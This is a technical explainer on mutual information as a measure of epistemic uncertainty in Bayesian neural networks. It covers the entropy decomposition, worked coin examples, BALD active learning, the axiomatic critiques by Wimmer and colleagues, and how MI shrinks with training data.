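# Mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, and where evaluation scores mislead

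## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how does mutual information measure it?

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over settings, which reflects how plausible each one is given the data. It combines the predictions of many settings, and the more plausible ones count for more.

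Keeping many settings also lets researchers compare them. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) interpret agreement among the sampled networks as low uncertainty and disagreement as high uncertainty. Researchers usually measure this disagreement with mutual information (MI) and commonly report the result as the network's epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

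Such a number is useful when a model receives unfamiliar input. In the introduction to his 2016 doctoral thesis on uncertainty in deep learning, Yarin Gal imagines a website that identifies dog breeds and receives a photo of a cat. The photo is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike anything in the training data. The site will still return a breed, but a high uncertainty value would warn the user not to rely on it. Gal makes the same case for medical scans that show unfamiliar structures and for self-driving cars in unfamiliar scenes.

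### The posterior and the predictive distribution

Bayesian training begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ before any data arrive. Each setting of the weights assigns some probability to the labels in the training data D, and Bayes' rule combines this probability with the prior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their effect. The denominator p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior sum to one. For a new input x, the predictive distribution averages the predictions of all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

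p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

If half the posterior gives an outcome probability 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the predictive distribution gives it 0.5.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network of realistic size, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of possibly millions of weights. Practitioners instead use an approximate posterior, either a simpler distribution or a set of samples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the methods, five of which matter most here.

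Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the plausible settings, and records where the particle goes. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior, so researchers use it as the reference in small networks, but it requires a great deal of computation. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) requires less. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution and adjusts the means and variances to bring the joint distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

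Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout amounts to a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so a user can leave it on at prediction time and treat each random pass through the network as one posterior sample. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, narrow in directions where the training loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starts. Deep ensembles were proposed as an alternative to Bayesian methods, though many researchers now treat the members as rough samples from the posterior.

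Whatever the method, a user typically gets a handful or a few dozen predictions for the same input. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the method that produces these predictions and the measure that summarizes them are separate choices. MI is calculated the same way whether the samples come from HMC, dropout or an ensemble.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of predicting the next flip of a coin you have just been handed. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the flip. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains when the true probabilities are known. But you have seen only a few flips, so you also have epistemic uncertainty about whether the coin favours heads or tails. A thousand more flips would remove nearly all of this epistemic uncertainty,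 but the next flip would be as random as before.

Many authors therefore call epistemic uncertainty reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also use these labels but point out that they depend on what one holds fixed. In one example, two classes overlap when the data contain a single feature, so some points look irreducibly ambiguous. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the ambiguity. Gal's thesis avoids the labels for a similar reason, since a more precise instrument can reduce measurement noise. The split therefore depends on the choice of inputs and the class of models. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

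Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is about which model within a chosen class is best and shrinks as data accumulate, and model uncertainty, which is about whether that class was the right choice. A posterior over the weights of one architecture can express only approximation uncertainty, because every sample from it has that architecture.

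### Splitting the entropy in two

The standard way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the possible outcomes y, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome that is certain has 0 bits, and C equally likely outcomes have log₂ C bits.

For a fixed input, let p(y | θ) be the prediction from a single setting of the weights, p̄(y) the predictive distribution, and E an average over the posterior. The predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the predictive distribution and stands for total uncertainty. The expected entropy, E[H(p(y | θ))], is the average entropy of the single predictions and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The reasoning is that fixing the weights removes any doubt about which model is right, so the remaining entropy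 must be randomness in the outcome.

Two steps connect these quantities. Since p̄(y) is the average of the single predictions, it can be replaced by that average where it stands in front of the logarithm:

H(p̄) = −E[ Σ p(y | θ) log₂ p̄(y) ]

Then log₂ p̄(y) equals log₂ p(y | θ) minus log₂ of the ratio p(y | θ) / p̄(y), which gives

H(p̄) = E[ −Σ p(y | θ) log₂ p(y | θ) ] + E[ Σ p(y | θ) log₂ ( p(y | θ) / p̄(y) ) ]

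The left-hand term of the sum is the expected entropy. The remaining term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. In words:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + MI

The sum inside the average in this derivation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a single prediction from the predictive distribution. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so MI is the average distance of the individual predictions from their mean. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) give this form alongside the entropy difference in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so MI is never negative and is zero only when all the posterior samples make the same prediction.

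In practice one has T samples and not a whole posterior, and the formula becomes

MI ≈ H( (1/T) Σₜ pₜ ) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

where pₜ is the prediction of sample t. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, used this version with Monte Carlo dropout to compute an uncertainty value for every pixel of a street scene. One runs the network T times on the same input, averages the probabilities, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the average of the T separate entropies.

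The estimate cannot exceed log₂ C bits for C classes or log₂ T bits for T samples, so an ensemble of five networks cannot give more than 2.32 bits, however many classes there are. Wimmer and colleagues warn that an ensemble of five to ten members only coarsely approximates the full distribution and tends to miss predictions to which the posterior gives little weight.

### A worked example

In this example, a question has two possible answers and the posterior is reduced to two samples. The table lists the probability of "yes" under each sample and the resulting quantities in bits.

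| Predictions of the two samples | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

If two samples predict 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each sample has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, so the MI is the remaining 0.531 bits. The KL form gives the same answer, since 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 for one sample and, by symmetry, for the other. Someone who knows that a coin is heavily biased, but not in which direction, has the same kind of uncertainty.

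If both samples predict 0.5, the average prediction is the same and total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric, as with a coin known to be fair, so MI is zero. The two cases have the same predictive distribution, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. If both samples predict 0.95, total uncertainty is low and MI is again zero.

The lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* use a classification problem with one input variable to show where in the input space each pattern should ideally appear. Between −6 and −4, the training data clearly belong to one class, so all three quantities should be low. Around 4, the classes overlap, so expected entropy should be high and MI low. Between −2 and 2, there are no data, so MI should be high because many curves that fit the data on both sides differ in the gap. A data-free region is a part of the input space with no training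 examples, whether between clusters of data or beyond them.

Mutual information (MI) is zero when the sampled networks make the same prediction, whether or not the training data support that prediction. Suppose two sampled networks both give a probability of 0.95 at a point far from any training example, because both extend the same trend in the same direction, and the true probability there is 0.2. MI is still zero, since it is calculated only from the predictions and doesn't take into account the distance to the nearest training example or the true probability.

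### From choosing experiments to reporting uncertainty

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed using mutual information to measure how much an experiment can be expected to reveal about an unknown parameter. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) still call it Lindley's measure in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty*, Box and Hill used it in 1967 to design experiments to discriminate between rival chemical models, and MacKay connected it to neural networks in 1992. MacKay was studying active learning, in which the learning system chooses which examples to have labeled.

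For active learning the natural starting point is the weights. One wants the input x whose label y should, on average, reduce the entropy of the posterior the most:

MI = H(θ | D) − E[ H(θ | D, x, y) ]

The average here is over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution. Computing the expression directly is hard because it requires the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of weights, and a new posterior for every combination of candidate input and possible label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) avoids both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label carries as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the label, so the expression equals the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy of the label given the weights. This form needs only one posterior and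 entropies computed from a few output probabilities.

They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects the inputs on which plausible parameter settings disagree most. BALD distinguishes the top two rows of the table, but predictive entropy ranks them equally, so a learner that relies on entropy alone can keep selecting examples that are pure noise. Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, statistical models that place a distribution directly over functions, rather than neural networks. But as *BatchBALD* (2019) notes, the method requires only that the model be Bayesian. In astronomy, *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applied it to neural networks to choose which galaxies to label.

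Gal's 2016 thesis brought the measure into deep learning but used it differently, to describe the uncertainty in a single prediction. Mukhoti and Gal credit the thesis with the approach that became standard for classification, which measures total uncertainty with predictive entropy and the epistemic part with MI. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) then gives the full decomposition for BNNs with complicated noise and tests whether the epistemic part behaves as it should.

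In one of their tests, a small network learned a wavy curve from 750 points. Most of the points lay in three clusters, and the noise varied along the curve. The estimated MI was high where points were scarce and low where they were dense, while total uncertainty did not identify the sparse regions. They also let the network choose its own training data for 150 rounds and measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to held-out data (higher is better). On the noisy curve, choosing by MI gave −1.79, against −1.92 for choosing by total uncertainty. The gap was wider on a simulated control problem, at 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places, the two strategies performed about equally. These were toy problems with only a few input variables, but they are reasonable evidence that the decomposition can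 work when the approximate posterior is good.

By the time Wimmer and colleagues reviewed its uses, researchers had applied the decomposition to filtering unreliable automatic assessments of spoken language, anticipating accidents in autonomous driving and finding ambiguous cases in medical diagnosis. Active learning only needs MI to rank inputs, because the system labels whichever input has the highest MI. When MI is used to report uncertainty, people interpret the value itself, and take a value near zero to mean that the network has little left to learn about that input. Success in active learning is weaker evidence that MI values can be interpreted this way than that MI ranks inputs well.

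### The formula for regression

When the network predicts a continuous quantity rather than a class, the same decomposition holds with differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Depeweg and colleagues use this form. In the simplest case, it gives a short formula.

Suppose that the outcome equals an unknown function value plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and that the posterior for the function value at the input in question is Gaussian with variance v. The predictive distribution is then Gaussian with variance v + s². A Gaussian with variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Predictive entropy is therefore ½ log₂(2πe(v + s²)), expected entropy is ½ log₂(2πes²), and subtracting one from the other leaves

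MI = ½ log₂(1 + v/s²)

If the posterior variance v equals the noise variance, MI is 0.5 bits. If v is a hundred times the noise variance, MI is about 3.33 bits. This hundredfold increase in v raises MI less than sevenfold because MI grows logarithmically. MI has no upper limit here, unlike in classification with a fixed number of classes.

The formula depends only on the ratio of v to s². If the posterior variance stays at 1 and the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01, MI rises from 0.5 to 3.33 bits, although the plausible functions are as far apart as before. A BNN with the wrong noise level can therefore give the wrong MI even if its posterior variance is right. Depeweg and colleagues also split the total variance v + s² into an epistemic part v and an aleatoric part s². This epistemic part does not change with the noise, but it is in squared units of the outcome.

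### Where trust in the number can fail

A reported MI value can mislead because of the measure itself, the approximate posterior, or the score researchers used to evaluate it. These problems are independent, so fixing one does not fix the others.

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics above but dispute that MI is a suitable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their objection would apply even if the posterior were exact.

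The approximate posterior can fail even if the measure is sound. Mutual information is computed from samples of that posterior, so if the approximation leaves out plausible settings of the weights, the samples may agree in a region without data where samples from the exact posterior would disagree. Depeweg and colleagues saw a hint of this in their experiments. Their preferred approximation split the uncertainty much as HMC did, but variational inference on the same problems did not.

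Uncertainty estimates are hard to evaluate because, as Mukhoti and Gal observe, there are no ground-truth uncertainties to compare them with. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, such as prediction error, log-likelihood, the match between reported uncertainty and observed error, and success at detecting OOD inputs. Most of these are averages over test points, which usually come from the same regions of input space as the training data. A network can score well on them and still have an MI close to zero in a region where it had no training examples.

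## Does mutual information measure ignorance or disagreement?

Suppose the posterior is exact, so any remaining fault lies in the measure. At a given input, each setting of the weights gives every outcome a probability, so the posterior implies a belief about those probabilities. With two outcomes, this is like a belief about a coin's probability of landing heads. One person may be sure that this probability is close to 0.5, while another thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1.

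Wimmer and colleagues list six properties, or axioms, that they think measures of uncertainty should have. They argue that MI lacks three of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Objection to the entropy measures |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No kind of uncertainty is ever negative. | None |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the bias. | None |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every bias is equally plausible. | MI fails |
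| A3 | Spreading a belief out around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version), or always raises them (strict version). | MI fails; predictive entropy fails the strict version |
| A4 | Moving a belief towards even odds, without changing its shape, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. | None |
| A5 | Moving a belief sideways, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same. | MI fails |

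Their objections rest on a handful of beliefs about a coin. Direct calculation gives these values in bits, each rounded separately:

| Belief about the bias | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |
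| Either 0.45 or 0.95, equally likely | 0.881 | 0.640 | 0.242 |

### Knowing nothing and being torn between two answers

Under the uniform belief, the average bias is 0.5, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. Expected entropy is the average entropy of all the possible coins:

∫₀¹ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

This leaves an MI of 0.28 bits. If someone is instead sure that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and thinks both equally likely, predictive entropy is still 1 bit. But each possible coin is perfectly predictable, so expected entropy is zero and MI is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

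Wimmer and colleagues think MI should be higher for the uniform belief than for the two-point belief. Statisticians often use a uniform belief to represent knowing nothing, whereas the person with the two-point belief has ruled out every bias except two. Yet MI is more than three times as high for the two-point belief, and the decomposition treats most of the uncertainty in the uniform belief as aleatoric.

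They explain that MI is the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. Predictions of 0 and 1 are as far as possible from their mean of 0.5. Under the uniform belief, many plausible biases are near 0.5 and contribute very little to the average. They conclude that MI is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

The values are correct, and they measure how much a single flip of the coin reveals about its bias. Under the two-point belief, one flip reveals the bias completely, which gives 1 bit of information. Under the uniform belief, a first flip of heads raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves a wide range of biases plausible. The entropy of the belief falls by only 0.28 bits, which equals the MI. MI can therefore be low even when a person is very ignorant, if one more observation would teach them little.

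How serious this is for A2 depends on whether a uniform belief represents complete ignorance. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) call the axiom "not without controversy" in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also doubts it, because someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for thinking all possibilities equally likely. Whether a belief is uniform also depends on the scale. If every probability of heads is equally plausible, some values of the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of heads to the probability of tails) are more plausible than others. Neural networks usually compute their outputs on the log-odds scale before converting them to probabilities.

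But even without A2, the comparison between the two beliefs shows that MI cannot measure how many possibilities remain open. MI is higher for the person who has excluded nearly every bias than for the person who has excluded none.

### Moving a belief sideways

The uniform beliefs on [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85] both have a width of 0.4, so by A5 they should have the same epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues report an MI of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. They add that if location matters at all, the belief centred on 0.5 should be more uncertain, but its MI is lower.

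The order is right, but 0.08 is too high. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, which differ by about 11% rather than a factor of two. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives 0.027 and 0.030 nats for the same beliefs. A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so these values agree with the direct calculation.

Location matters because the entropy curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1 than in the middle. For a narrow belief with mean μ and variance v, a standard approximation is

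MI ≈ v / (2μ(1 − μ)) nats

Both uniform beliefs have a variance of 0.0133, and the formula gives 0.038 and 0.042 bits, close to the exact values. The denominator shrinks as predictions approach 0 or 1, so the difference in MI can be much larger than in the published example. If two sampled networks predict 0.45 and 0.55, MI is 0.007 bits. If they predict 0 and 0.1, it is 0.052 bits, about seven times as much, although the predictions are just as far apart.

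Sale and colleagues regard this as a fault. In their view, epistemic uncertainty should reflect only how much someone knows, not the randomness that this knowledge implies. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, defend the dependence on location. They are concerned with rare but serious classes, such as a sight-threatening eye disease. If the average predicted probability μ of a class is 0.01, the variance of the predictions cannot exceed about 0.01, however strongly the sampled networks disagree. Variance alone would therefore hide disagreement about rare classes, and dividing by μ counteracts this.

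The choice of scale matters here too. On the log-odds scale, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is 1.69 wide and the one from 0.45 to 0.85 is 1.94 wide, so the belief with the higher MI is also the wider one. A5 is reasonable for someone who cares about absolute differences in probability, but less reasonable for someone who thinks the step from 0% to 10% is bigger than the step from 45% to 55%.

### Does more disagreement ever lower mutual information?

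Wimmer and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that MI violates A3. This would be the most damaging of the three failures, because if spreading the predictions further apart around the same mean could lower MI, then MI would not reliably measure even disagreement.

But the proposition is false. Let h(θ) be the entropy of a coin with bias θ. To spread the belief out without moving its mean, one adds to each θ a random amount z that averages zero. The mean bias stays the same, and so does the predictive entropy, which depends only on the mean. The function h is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, and Jensen's inequality then gives

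E[h(θ + z) | θ] ≤ h(θ)

Expected entropy therefore cannot rise, and since MI is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, MI cannot fall. Because h is strictly concave, MI rises whenever z is not always zero, so it also satisfies the strict version of the axiom. The same argument works for more than two classes.

The paper's example does not support the proposition either. It moves from a belief split equally between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief on [0, 1]. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so A3 does not apply. MI rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, which fits the argument Wimmer and colleagues had just made that epistemic uncertainty should rise when a belief spreads over more possibilities.

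The proceedings page for Wimmer and colleagues' paper carries no correction. Sale, Bengs and colleagues repeated the claim in December 2023 in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification: A Distance-Based Approach*. Later that month, Sale, Hofman and colleagues, who include four of the five original authors, wrote in a footnote that the claim "seems to be incorrect" and referred to a proof in their appendix. The footnote does not name the axiom, but it must be A3, because their main text still treats A2 and A5 as violated. Wimmer's 2025 thesis does not repeat the claim about spread in its critique of entropy measures, which covers the representation of ignorance and the problem of additivity. The error nonetheless persisted in February 2026, when Toure and Stephens cited Proposition 4 and presented satisfying A3 as an advantage of their approximation to MI.

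The objection to predictive entropy does hold, because predictive entropy depends only on the mean. Spreading a belief more widely around the same mean leaves the entropy unchanged, which violates the strict version of A3. But Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue the uncertainty about the outcome is the same in such cases.

### What one would gain by knowing the true probabilities

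The best defence of MI is that it was never meant to measure the width of a belief. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each outcome and is scored by log-loss, a penalty of −log₂ of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster has only the belief, the best forecast is the predictive distribution, and its expected penalty is the predictive entropy. If the forecaster learned the coin's true bias, the best forecast would be that bias, and its expected penalty would be the entropy of that coin. The average of this penalty over the belief is the expected entropy.

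MI is the difference between the two penalties, which Sale and colleagues describe as the expected reduction in log-loss from knowing the true probabilities. Learning the bias cuts the expected penalty from 1 bit to zero under the two-point belief, but only to 0.72 bits under the uniform belief, because many of the possible coins are nearly fair and would still be hard to predict. The uniform belief represents more ignorance about the coin, but removing that ignorance would help less in predicting the next flip.

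The ranking can change if one has to predict more than one flip. For ten flips of the same coin, knowing the bias would reduce the expected penalty by 1.23 bits in total under the uniform belief. Under the two-point belief, the reduction is still 1 bit, because only two sequences are possible. The reduction is larger under the uniform belief from seven flips onward. An insurer pricing thousands of similar policies is more like someone predicting many flips, so the MI for a single outcome can understate how much the insurer's ignorance matters.

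MI is thus a sound way to answer a narrow question about the next outcome, but a low value does not necessarily mean that the network has determined the probabilities precisely.

### The dispute over adding the two parts

Predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus MI. This is a mathematical identity, but researchers dispute whether its two parts correspond to two real kinds of uncertainty.

The true aleatoric uncertainty depends only on the coin, so it is zero if the coin always lands heads and 1 bit if the coin is fair. A person with a uniform belief would report an expected entropy of 0.72 bits in both cases. Wimmer and colleagues therefore describe expected entropy as the learner's best guess at the aleatoric uncertainty, and note that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Because this guess depends on the learner's belief, ignorance distorts the part of the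 uncertainty that is supposed to exclude it. Wimmer adds in a thesis that the distortion is likely to be worst when data are scarce, which is when people most need the uncertainty estimates.

They also argue that ideal measures could not be additive. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If that maximum is the same for both, say 1 bit, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty. But most real coins have some randomness, so their true aleatoric uncertainty is above zero. At best, they say, the difference gives a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. The measures could still be additive if they had different scales. They mention a proposal for sets of probability distributions in which epistemic uncertainty can be twice as high as aleatoric uncertainty.

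This argument does not reveal a contradiction in the entropy measures, because MI violates A2 by not reaching its maximum under a uniform belief. It does show that no measure can have all the desired properties, so anyone who insists on A2 and a common scale must give up the simple sum. It is also a good reason not to present expected entropy as the noise level of the data unless MI is low and there are other grounds to trust the posterior.

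### A guess about what more data would do

If expected entropy is a guess, then so is MI. Suppose someone with a uniform belief about the coin's bias could flip it forever. Their predictive entropy would fall from 1 bit to zero if the coin always lands heads, but would end back at 1 bit if it is fair. The MI of 0.28 bits is the average fall over all the coins they consider plausible, and it may be far from the fall for their actual coin.

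*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the posterior would converge to a single parameter setting given unlimited data, MI is the estimate of the eventual fall in predictive entropy that minimizes expected squared error under the learner's own beliefs. The estimate can still be inaccurate, and can even have the wrong sign, because MI is never negative but predictive entropy can rise. For example, someone who is fairly sure that a coin lands heads about 90% of the time starts with a predictive entropy of about 0.47 bits. If the coin is actually fair, more flips will raise the entropy towards 1 bit.

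They tested the estimate on two very simple models, one for discrete and one for continuous data. Both allowed exact Bayesian inference and were certain to find the true process eventually. They compared MI after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations with the true long-run fall in predictive entropy, and averaged the squared errors over 50 random seeds. MI could be a poor estimate after few observations, but it improved with more. They attribute the error to the model's poor simulation of future data when it has seen little, and a better approximation to the posterior would not remove it because the posterior was already exact.

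This doesn't explain why MI works so well in active learning. In the setups examined, including image classification, current predictive entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall better than MI. If the long-run fall were what mattered, choosing examples by predictive entropy should have produced the better classifiers, but choosing by MI did.

Their explanation is that active learning chooses one label or a few at a time, so it needs only a short-run estimate. MI also estimates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, and in the two simple models it tracked this quantity more closely than it tracked the long-run fall in uncertainty. They do not claim that the result holds in every setting, and they note that targeting the predictions of interest can work better than targeting the parameters. Still, this explains how MI can be good for choosing data even though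 its value is a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data would remove.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also propose starting instead from a decision and a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible mistake would be. Uncertainty is then the loss the learner expects from the best available action. This gives variance if the loss is squared error and entropy if it is log-loss. Two people facing different decisions may therefore be right to use different measures. How much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on how new data will be collected and how the model will learn from them, and the formula for MI includes neither.

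*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which MI accounts for all of the uncertainty but no amount of training data reduces it. This can happen, for example, with a coin that has either two heads or two tails and that nobody is allowed to flip. MI is 1 bit, and data from other coins will not change it. Young distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more samples can reduce from the kind that can be reduced only by collecting data in a different way.

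### Subjective risk and the missing link to reality

Alamri and colleagues (July 2026) also start from a loss function, but they bring the true probabilities into the calculation. They draw outcomes from the model's predictions and measure how surprising those outcomes would be under the true probabilities. The average surprise is the subjective risk. In the case of log-loss, with p the true distribution, p̄ the predictive distribution and p(y | θ) the prediction from one setting of the weights, it splits into three parts:

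expected subjective risk = KL(p̄ ‖ p) + MI + E[H(p(y | θ))]

The last two parts are MI, which Alamri and colleagues call "disagreement", and expected entropy, which they call "average predictive entropy". The KL divergence, which they call "grounding", measures how far the averaged prediction is from the truth.

In the earlier example, two sampled networks both predict 0.95 where the true probability is 0.2. MI is zero, but the grounding term is 1.94 bits. The grounding term captures the error that MI misses, but calculating it requires the true probability, which is rarely available outside simulations.

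Alamri and colleagues treat the axioms as constraints on the choice of loss, not as tests that every measure must pass. They prove that only losses with the same curvature everywhere, such as squared error, meet the requirement that a sideways move leave disagreement unchanged. Log-loss does not meet it because it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. This explains the conflict over A5 well, but it does not show which loss suits a given problem.

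They also avoid calling MI epistemic, because its formula contains nothing about learning. They recommend asking whether more data, more computation or a more flexible model would reduce the uncertainty. In one experiment, they trained networks of different widths on 20,000 examples from a problem whose true probabilities they knew. Predictions from networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Making the networks wider removed this excess, but more data would not have, so it would usually be classed as noise in the outcomes.

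## Does mutual information shrink as training data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty usually means the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. If MI measures it, MI should fall toward zero as the training set grows. *JUCAL* (2026) suggests using this reducibility as the formal definition of epistemic uncertainty, because one can measure it in the real world. MI does fall in simple models, at a rate one can calculate. Results for neural networks are mixed, and in some problems even the exact MI never falls.

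### A coin tossed n times

Suppose someone starts with a uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads, p, and then tosses the coin n times. The belief narrows around p, and its variance is soon close to p(1 − p)/n. For a narrow belief, MI is about the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), so

MI ≈ [p(1 − p)/n] / [2p(1 − p)] = 1/(2n) nats ≈ 0.72/n bits

A coin's probability of heads, p, cancels out of the mutual information (MI). From the same number of tosses, p can be estimated more precisely for a lopsided coin than for a fair one, but MI magnifies differences in p near 0 and 1 by a factor that offsets this. The exact MI is 0.0070 bits after 50 heads in 100 tosses and also after 90 heads in 100.

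The table compares the approximation with the exact values when half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Standard deviation of the belief | Exact MI (bits) | 1/(2n), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.279 | – |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.00072 | 0.00072 |

Reported MI values are often tiny because MI scales with the variance of the belief, which is the square of its width. A belief that is ten times narrower has a hundredth of the MI. After 100 coin tosses, any probability of heads from about 40% to 60% is still plausible, yet MI is below 1% of its maximum. An MI of 0.007 bits can therefore accompany an error of several percentage points in the predicted probability.

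### The same rate in larger models

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive a general version for classifiers with any number of classes and parameters. As n grows,

MI ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ nats

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k at the given input, and σₖ²/n is approximately the posterior variance of the predicted probability. For a coin, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both outcomes, so the sum is (1 − p) + p = 1 and the result is again 1/(2n). For a die with C sides, the sum is C − 1, so MI after 100 rolls of a ten-sided die is about 0.065 bits.

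Averaging the formula over inputs from the training distribution makes its sum equal the number of parameters d, so the average MI is d/(2n) nats. It should therefore increase with the number of parameters and decrease as training data grow.

The derivation requires that the model class contain the true process and that only one setting of the parameters produce it (identifiability). Neural networks violate the second condition because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The formula also holds only when training examples far outnumber parameters. For a network with 62,000 weights and 600 training examples, d/(2n) is about 52 nats, but MI for ten classes cannot exceed 2.3 nats, so studying networks like this requires experiments.

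### Training on 1% to 100% of the data

Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The MNIST network had about 62,000 weights and the CIFAR-10 network about 64 million. They computed MI from either a deep ensemble of ten networks or ten samples of a Laplace approximation, and averaged the results over the test images and three runs. They expected MI to start high and fall as the training data grew, while the aleatoric estimate rose towards a constant.

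The table gives their results as fractions of the largest possible value.

| Data and method | MI, 1% of data | MI, 10% | MI, 100% | Expected entropy, 1% | Expected entropy, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| MNIST, Laplace | 0.766 | 0.531 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.232 | 0.152 | 0.071 | 0.710 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.028 | 0.636 | 0.046 |

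Using all the training data instead of 1% reduced MI in all four cases, but only by a factor of between 3 and 11, whereas the 1/(2n) rule would give a factor of 100. In three of the four cases, MI was already low with 1% of the data. For the MNIST ensemble, trained on only about 600 digits, it was below 2% of the maximum. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble, MI rose at first, from 0.23 with 1% of the data to 0.33 with 2%.

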